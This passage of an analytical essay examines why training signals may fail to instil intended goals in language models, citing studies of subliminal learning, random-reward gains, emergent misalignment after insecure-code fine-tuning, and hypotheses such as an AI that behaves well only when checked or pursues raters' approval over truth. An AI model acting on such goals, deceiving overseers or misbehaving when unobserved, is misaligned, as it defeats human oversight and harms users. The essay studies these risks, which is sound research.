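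The effect also depended on the opening instruction. A student trained with the line "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI" named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with that line, and 0.9% of the time when the line referred to Qwen instead. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of the training settings. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so they could not check whether this also holds for the GPT models in the original experiment. For the learner-relative account, their results mean that the learner includes both the starting weights and the choice of which parameters training can change. That choice can determine whether training on the same numbers passes on a preference.

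It is less clear whether the students acquire a goal. Some go beyond naming the animal and answer in character, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a test with a teacher that loves owls can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to bring them up.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, changed the reward instead of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, and replaced the correct grades with increasingly poor substitutes. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4% before this reinforcement learning.

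| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| Its answer is the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 points |
| Its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin lands heads | 21.4 points |
| It puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

A fair coin used as a grader has 1 bit of entropy per attempt, as much as the best possible grader, whichever model is being trained. But its mutual information with correctness is zero. On the learner-relative account, any improvement has to come from what the model and the training algorithm already contain, so it may be large for one model and absent in another.

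Shao's group found such a difference when they trained eight more models. Llama and OLMo models usually stayed level or got worse when rewarded by coin flip or for wrong answers. The gain also depended little on the entropy of the rewards. With a reward probability of one in a thousand, each reward has only 0.011 bits of entropy, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually improved about as much as with a fair coin. The flips still select one of the many models that training could reach, but the particular flips can't matter much if the model improves at every such reward probability.

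The group traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

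Shao and colleagues think random rewards strengthen the habit because of clipping, a rule that limits how far a round of updates can move a token's probability. Beyond the limit, the training algorithm, GRPO, ignores updates that would move the probability further but applies those that would move it back. Without clipping, the average push from a random reward would be zero, because GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same problem. This holds even if most rewarded attempts happened to be right, because most penalised attempts would then be right as well.

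Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the resulting bias with a 20% limit on the relative change in a token's probability. A token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach. But it can fall below its lower limit, where random rewards push it back up, so on balance it becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 50% can cross either limit, at 40% or 60%, and the effects roughly cancel. So training favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao's group disabled clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

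### The objection that the test had leaked

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping has this bias, but argue that it mainly brought out memorised answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

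They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, with 700 for training and 300 for testing at each of two difficulty levels. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none, and rewards for wrong answers made its performance collapse. This is good evidence against a general benefit from random rewards, though the comparison isn't exact. Exact answers were so rare that the correct reward had to give partial credit for close ones, and the habits that help on competition problems may be less useful for calculations with random numbers.

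Shao's own results also partly fit the objection. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems are newer than all the models tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the substitutes changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a separate complaint about the starting scores. They argue that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what careful prompting gets from the model before that training. Wu's group found that much of Qwen's apparent gain was adaptation to the prompt format.

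Leakage may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that Wu's group observed leakage only in test sets such as MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers a third explanation alongside clipping and leakage, based on the strength of the model. Supporters of this explanation report gains outside the Qwen family and consider the clipping bias too small to carry a signal. The review treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

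Whether the model already held a useful method or a list of answers matters a great deal to a developer, who would want the method, but it makes little difference to the bit count because the coin-flip rewards supplied neither. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the learner's effect better than a comparison between model families can. It gives two checkpoints identical attempts and identical random rewards, and one checkpoint changes more than the other. In a related test, an OLMo-2 model trained under random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt also affects which of a model's existing habits training strengthens.

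### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to take over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the well-known 20% rate of harmful answers comes from eight questions that the original team picked after seeing the results. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose.

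The educational version is the more informative control because its replies contain the same kind of code. Someone who counts only the bits in the replies gets the same number with or without the educational purpose, and would expect the same result. But a learner that also reads the request can interpret the two datasets differently.

Suppose there are three hypotheses about how a model should behave: it should be careful everywhere, careless only in code, or harmful in general. Given an ordinary coding request, a careful assistant writes a flaw 5% of the time and the other two do so 90% of the time (invented figures). Each flawed reply then favours each of the other two hypotheses over the careful one by a factor of 18, or 4.2 bits. If the user asks for a flaw to use in a class, all three assistants would supply it, so the reply is not evidence for any hypothesis over the others.

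The hypotheses "careless only in code" and "harmful in general" predict the flawed replies equally well. If the general hypothesis starts with four times the weight of the narrow one, it still has four times the weight after 6,000 examples. The labels contain many bits, but none that distinguish these two hypotheses, so the prior determines which one the learner favors.

### Why the broad change may be easier

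The example only assumes that the prior favours the general hypothesis. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Soligo and colleagues that supports this assumption. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable when they disturbed the weights.

In PAC-Bayes terms, efficiency can naturally be read as closeness to the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian of width σ centred on the starting weights, and the posterior is a Gaussian of the same width centred a distance d away, the KL divergence between them is d²/(2σ²) nats. A solution that needs a smaller change in the weights is therefore closer to the prior. This prior makes the calculation easy, but nobody has shown that fine-tuning follows it.

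*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests why the general change might be small. It extends the effect to bad advice in other fields, with 6,000 requests in each. Subtly wrong replies caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones. The paper explains the effect by proposing that pretraining has already given the model features for different kinds of character, and that fine-tuning strengthens a bad one. If such a feature exists, a message that turns it up can be much shorter than one that describes bad behaviour from scratch, as in the dispute over a direction for "goodness". Zhang and colleagues caution that talk of personas may describe a correlation more than a mechanism.

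They also varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution, but no run produced a model that fitted the bad data as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. Their data included human answers from a chemistry forum, which also caused broad misbehaviour. This helps to rule out the possibility that the bad examples carried a hidden trait from the model that wrote them, as the number sequences did.

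The breadth of the change can vary, however. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests but misbehaved when the opening instruction was about coding. They did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. This fits the three-hypothesis example, since good answers to ordinary questions are evidence against "harmful in general" but not against "harmful when the context looks like coding".

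The learner-relative account explains other results less well. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. The same code therefore affected different learners differently. The account allows this but doesn't explain why large models should be more susceptible. In the runs where the effect appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before broad misbehaviour became detectable.

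That delay doesn't fit the example well, because a Bayesian learner would keep the ratio between the narrow and general hypotheses fixed, so bad code and general misbehaviour should grow together. Part of the delay may come from the method, since Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a statistically significant change, and such a test could miss a small change. Any delay the method doesn't explain is evidence that training doesn't weigh hypotheses as Bayes' rule requires.

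### How closely training follows Bayes' rule

In all three experiments, researchers observed what a model did after training but did not measure a prior. Saying "the prior favoured it" explains little if one can say so only after seeing the result. It explains more when something researchers measured or changed before training predicts the result. Zhang and colleagues measured the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning, and these accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how well it behaved on those questions afterwards.

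*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) comes closer to changing the prior itself. It pretrained small models on artificial tasks with four different amounts of misaligned data, then gave each model the same eight steps of narrow fine-tuning. For a hard task, the spread of misbehaviour to other areas, relative to the change in the trained area, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned pretraining data grew.

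More direct evidence comes from much smaller networks, in which gradient descent finds a given function about as often as random sampling of weights does. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports this agreement for two training methods. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found it across a range of architectures and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size, learning rate and optimiser.

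Those networks started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from one pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning a language model approximates Bayesian updating. Two of the 2025 experiments give reasons to doubt that it does. A Bayesian learner that knew the rewards were coin flips would ignore them, but Qwen changed a great deal, and the reliable part of its improvement depended on a clipping rule. Schreiber and Goldstein also retrained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the usual learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Bayes' rule has no learning rate, so a prior over goals inferred from GPT-4o's behaviour after training at one learning rate may not predict what it learns at another.

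## Why plenty of bits does not secure the intended goal

What a model learns depends heavily on its starting point, so a model pretrained on trillions of words by and about people might seem well placed to learn what people value. This suggests the opposite conclusion from the crude argument.

### The surplus argument

1. Human values take at most K bits to describe.
2. Pretraining and feedback together supply B bits, and B is far larger than K.
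3. A learner that receives more bits than a goal requires will learn that goal.
4. Therefore, training will instil human values.

Like the crude argument, this one is a reconstruction from premises that circulate separately. Premise 1 could be supported by Wentworth's estimate, which is based on the 6 billion bits of the genome. Premise 2 could be supported by the 30 trillion tokens of training text, which at 1 bit per token supply 5,000 times as many bits. Wentworth does not draw the argument's conclusion.

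The crude argument is that training must fail if N < K, and the surplus argument is that it will succeed if B > K. Both compare a Shannon quantity with a description length. The crude argument at least resembles a true theorem, because mutual information limits how much a learner can find out from its labels. Premise 3 instead requires a guarantee that the learner will find out at least a certain amount.

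Shannon proved that a sender can transmit messages over a noisy channel, almost without error, at any rate below the channel's capacity. His proof assumes that the sender knows the message and chooses a code to suit the channel, and that the receiver has the codebook. But people didn't write the text on the internet to encode human values, and a program usually chooses the pairs that annotators label.

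### Labels on which two goals agree

Suppose a system could learn the goal of reporting every mistake it makes, or the goal of reporting only the mistakes that somebody might discover. Annotators can penalise an unreported mistake only if they find it, so the two goals may call for the same behaviour on every labelled input. In that case, no number of labels would change a Bayesian learner's odds between the goals, as with the two hypotheses that predicted the insecure code equally well.

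The conclusion holds for any training method, including gradient descent, which isn't Bayesian updating. Two developers could start with the same weights, inputs and random seed, with one wanting the first goal and the other wanting the second. If both label honestly, they give the same labels and end up with the same model. Unless that model satisfies both developers, at least one of them has failed. The labels may have settled a million other questions about how the model behaves, but they don't distinguish between these two goals.

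### Goals that differ on one input in 100,000

Suppose instead that the two goals do disagree on inputs the developer can label, but only on one in 100,000. The probability that 10,000 random inputs include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the learner starts with equal weight on the two goals and the labeller makes no mistakes, the 10,000 labels convey on average 0.095 bits about which goal is right, although their format could carry 10,000 bits. With 50,000 labels, the probability that they settle which goal is right rises to 39%, and about 300,000 labels are needed for it to reach 95%.

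A bound on error won't reveal that a predictor follows the wrong goal. If a predictor has a code of 137 bits or fewer and fits all 10,000 labels, the Occam bound limits its error to 1% with 99% confidence. A predictor that follows the wrong goal has an error of 0.001%, a thousandth of that limit. To certify an error below 0.001%, the developer would need about 460,000 fresh test labels, all predicted correctly.

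An error rate of 0.001%, though it would be excellent for many purposes, is a poor measure of safety if the most is at stake on the rare inputs, such as a chance to copy the system's weights or move a large sum of money unnoticed. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs one dollar and a mistake on a rare input costs ten million. A predictor that is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs costs an average of one cent per input, while one that is wrong only on the rare inputs costs an average of 100 dollars. A system that handles ten million requests a day would meet about 100 of the rare inputs daily. It might meet more, because the one-in-100,000 rate describes the training source, and a system that acts in the world can help create such situations.

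### Choosing the inputs

A developer who knows where the two goals differ can request a label for an input on which they disagree. If the label is error-free, it gives a full bit of information about which goal is right, compared with an average of 0.00001 bits for a random input. A developer who doesn't know where the goals differ could train two predictors, one for each goal, and run both on a million unlabelled inputs. The predictors would disagree on about ten inputs, and only those would need labels.

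Adding labelled cases that distinguish the intended goal from a rival requires the developer to have thought of the rival. Training several models and comparing them can reveal rivals nobody thought of, but not if all the models share the same wrong goal. The developer might also have to include many such cases, because a network may learn little from one unusual label among 10,000, even though a Bayesian learner would rule out one of the goals at once. A sample weighted towards unusual inputs no longer represents the ordinary source of inputs, so a bound on average error needs a separate random sample from that source.

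The labeller also has to know the right answer. One commenter on Wentworth's *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* said that if a sorting program is simple and sorts a good range of test lists correctly, we can be confident that it works. The commenter asked what the equivalent test would be for a plan meant to preserve human values, since a plan can look good without being good.

Some goals differ only in behavior that testing can't reveal. If the rival goal is to behave well whenever somebody is checking, and the system can always tell when that is, then the two goals agree on every labelled input. The rate of useful inputs is therefore zero, and the developer has to make a test look like ordinary use before any label can help.

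### Behaviour that fits many sets of values

Rare inputs eventually turn up if a developer collects enough labels. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) considers a problem that no amount of observation solves. It examines whether a machine could infer what a person wants from their behavior, given that people often fail to act in ways that would achieve their goals.

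In their set-up, a person's policy is a function that gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and represents everything about how the person makes decisions, including biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the person's policy. The observer knows the complete policy and how the environment works, so there is nothing left to observe.

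Every reward function can be paired with some planner to match the person's behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the person's policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on how badly a machine can do when it does not know the reward function. For any policy the machine follows on the person's behalf, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

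A preference for simple hypotheses is not enough here, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd. It often does solve similar problems, such as predicting a parity function's labels on inputs the learner has never seen.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and outputs the observed policy | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs |
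| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they least want to do |

The pairs in the table are simple because a short program can build each of them from any pair that fits. The program runs that pair's planner on its reward function to get the person's policy, then turns the policy into the pair in the table. Each pair in the table is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the shortest pair that fits. The real pair also has a mirror image, with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before using it. The two reversals cancel, so the mirror image produces the same behaviour from the opposite values, and its length also differs from that of the real pair by at most c.

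The size of c matters more than this argument implies. Under a prior that gives a pair of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), a difference of 20 bits amounts to odds of a million to one, even though 20 is negligible next to ten million. If the extra reversals make the mirror image 20 bits longer, a simplicity prior strongly favours the real values over their opposite.

The pairs in the table are a more serious threat if the real pair is much longer than the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it is, but present this as a conjecture. A realistic pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people's accounts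 of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Picking out one pair therefore requires many choices that the behaviour does not determine.

This conjecture is plausible but could be false. Perhaps the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour already combines what the person wants with a flawed way of pursuing it. Separating the two might then take few extra bits, so the real pair would be about as short as the absurd ones.

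### Assumptions about human rationality

Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the theorem fails in a trick language that encodes the real pair as a single 0, so they restrict it to "reasonable" languages. A pretrained language model's prior may well favour realistic pairs too, since its training text includes many descriptions of people wanting things and failing to get them, though this does not follow from the theorem. Developers could also avoid the problem by training the machine to copy what people do, which requires only the policy. But a copy repeats people's mistakes, and developers want to know the reward function precisely when they want the machine to do better than the person.

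Mindermann and Armstrong's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. They point out that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not get from observation alone.

Such an assumption can be as short as "People usually do better than chance at getting what they want", which rules out a person who always does what they least want to do. Measured in bits, as in the surplus argument, that sentence is tiny compared with trillions of tokens of text. But more observations of behaviour can't replace it, because every pair that fits predicts the same behaviour.

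The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but make random errors. Reward models in RLHF usually rely on a version of it, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer depends on how much higher its reward is. Mindermann and Armstrong think this assumption is too strong, because real mistakes are often systematic and a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Other researchers have allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. A more flexible approach starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adjusts its model of how the person plans to fit their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call this approach a promising first try.

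### When labels teach the labeller's mistakes

Random slips slow a learner down, but systematic mistakes can lead it to the wrong goal. Suppose 3% of comparisons pair a correct answer with a wrong one that sounds more confident, and annotators choose the wrong answer in 90% of these cases. The learner considers two hypotheses, that annotators want correct answers or that they want confident ones, and under both it expects random slips 10% of the time. The hypotheses agree on the other 97% of comparisons.

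Each time annotators choose the confident wrong answer, the evidence favours the second hypothesis, which is the wrong one, by a factor of nine, or 3.2 bits. One label in ten favours the right hypothesis by the same factor, so the average is about 2.5 bits per comparison towards the wrong one. About 1,500 of the 50,000 comparisons are of this kind, and together they supply about 3,800 bits of evidence for the wrong hypothesis. That is enough to make a learner almost certain of it, even if the learner initially favoured the right one by a factor of 2^1,000, and collecting twice as many labels would double the evidence.

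A better learner would also consider the hypothesis that annotators want correct answers but mistake confidence for correctness. This predicts exactly the same labels as the hypothesis that they want confident answers. The learner then faces Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, with annotators as the people it observes. To choose between the hypotheses, it needs either an assumption about how annotators make mistakes or evidence other than the labels, such as results from a program that checks the answers.

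### A claimed floor on error

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) makes a much more general claim about human error in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, which models human supervision as a channel between the true answer and the signal the learner receives. He argues that whenever the signal does not fully determine the true answer, the learner's error stays above a positive floor that more data, larger models and more computing cannot remove. He attributes the floor to random noise, distorted preferences and the limits of what people can express in language. Signals from outside the channel, such as the result of running a program, can lower or remove the floor.

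His main theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. It assumes that every predictor that best fits the human signal does worse on the true task than the best available predictor, by at least some positive amount. It concludes that a learner that converges to the best fit for the human signal has at least that much excess error. This is correct, but the question at issue is whether such a gap exists for a particular set of labels. If annotators flip 10% of binary labels at random, the signal doesn't determine the true answer, but the true rule is still the best predictor of the flipped labels, so the lower bound on excess error is zero.

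A model predicts from its weights and the input together, so a learner with the right rule built in predicts every answer even though its weights have zero mutual information with the answers. The information-theoretic version of the argument is therefore wrong to treat the mutual information between the true answers and the model's weights as a limit on how well the model can predict. The crude argument contains the same mistake.

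The theorem about RLHF is false as stated. According to the theorem, if people's feedback rewards the true utility plus a bias, any bias that varies between policies makes the optimal policy worse. But if the bias equals the true utility, feedback rewards twice the true utility, and the best policy is unchanged. The causal version is better supported, because if two possible truths lead people to give the same labels, no method can tell them apart from the labels alone. For the same reason, labels on which two goals agree can't separate those goals.

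The experiments add little support. On a public set of human preferences, three reward models trained only on human labels predicted 40–44% of held-out comparisons correctly, and mixing in a score from another language model raised this to 44–47%. Guessing would get 50%, so these models had not learned the preferences well enough to reveal a limit on learning from them. In a test on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 69.6% with the human signal alone to 100% with the outside signal alone. But the outside signal was whether each answer matched the answer key, and no such key exists for human values. Rodriguez Dominguez is right that independent checks can correct mistakes people share, and his main theorem describes the result wherever such mistakes change which predictor fits best.

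### Information about values and the ability to aim a system

The surplus argument also assumes that information about values is enough to give a system those values. Wentworth and a commenter disagreed about this under *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 1)*. The commenter objected to Wentworth's framing of alignment as a search for enough bits about human values. On the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky thinks the hardest part is getting a very capable AI to bring about any specified final result.

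The commenter argued that information about values is easy to get, since one can point a camera at almost anything or read almost anything online. But they said nobody knows how to use that information to narrow down policies or algorithms to those that produce a particular final result.

Wentworth replied that they are the same problem, because by his definition of a bit, data that can't narrow the search towards human values contain no information about them.

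The commenter answered that "information is an upper bound, not a lower bound" and gave the example of two people who have an excellent connection but share no language. They can still fail to communicate because they lack a translation. Defining information as whatever one knows how to use would depart from its technical meaning and hide the difficulty. The commenter was less concerned about locating human values among all possible values than about being unable to give an AI any of them.

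Wentworth granted that Shannon's formula measures the amount of information without defining what the information is about. He saw the difficulty as getting symbols or an AI's objective to refer reliably to particular things in the world. In *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)* he calls a version of this problem "the single most important barrier to alignment". People's values concern things in their own models of the world, such as other people's happiness, which no sensor measures directly. He agreed that if many different minds arrive at the same basic concepts, a developer could use those concepts to specify a result without first solving the problem of human values.

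The translation example supports Wentworth more than the commenter seems to have noticed. For a listener who doesn't know what the words mean, a message has almost no mutual information with what the speaker intends. A dictionary would supply the missing information, so the failure is partly a lack of information.

But the commenter is right about the last step. Let V be what people value and G the goal the system ends up with. Data can remove all of a learner's uncertainty about V while training leaves G unchanged. Wentworth's "search space" could be the possible values of V or the possible trained systems, and narrowing one need not narrow the other. Learning V and controlling G may still overlap as problems. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge thinks the alignment method and its target can't always be cleanly separated, so he rejects the view that researchers should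 first learn to align an AI to anything and only then study human values. If he is right, knowledge about V could help developers find a way to control G.

### Predicting preferences and being motivated by them

A fraudster may know exactly what a victim wants and use that knowledge to take the victim's money. A language model could likewise predict people's preferences very well without aiming to satisfy them. The surplus in premise 2 is information about V, so it does not establish the conclusion, which is about G.

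Suppose two systems contain the same accurate predictor of human preferences. One tries to do what people would prefer if they knew all the facts, and the other tries to get high ratings. They give the same reply when asked which of two answers people prefer, and they act identically wherever the rater knows all the relevant facts. If both predictors improve, the second system gets better at earning high ratings, including when the rater is mistaken. A developer therefore can't determine which system they have by testing how well it understands human values.

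A good predictor is still useful to the developer. If a model already represents what people would prefer on reflection, in a form that training can use, a few labels might be enough to make that its goal. Some of those labels must come from cases where a system with that goal would act differently from one that aims for raters' approval. In such a case, a rater would mistakenly approve of something the system can predict they would reject if they knew the facts. The developer has to know those facts to label the case correctly, and the system must have no sign that anyone but itself knows them.
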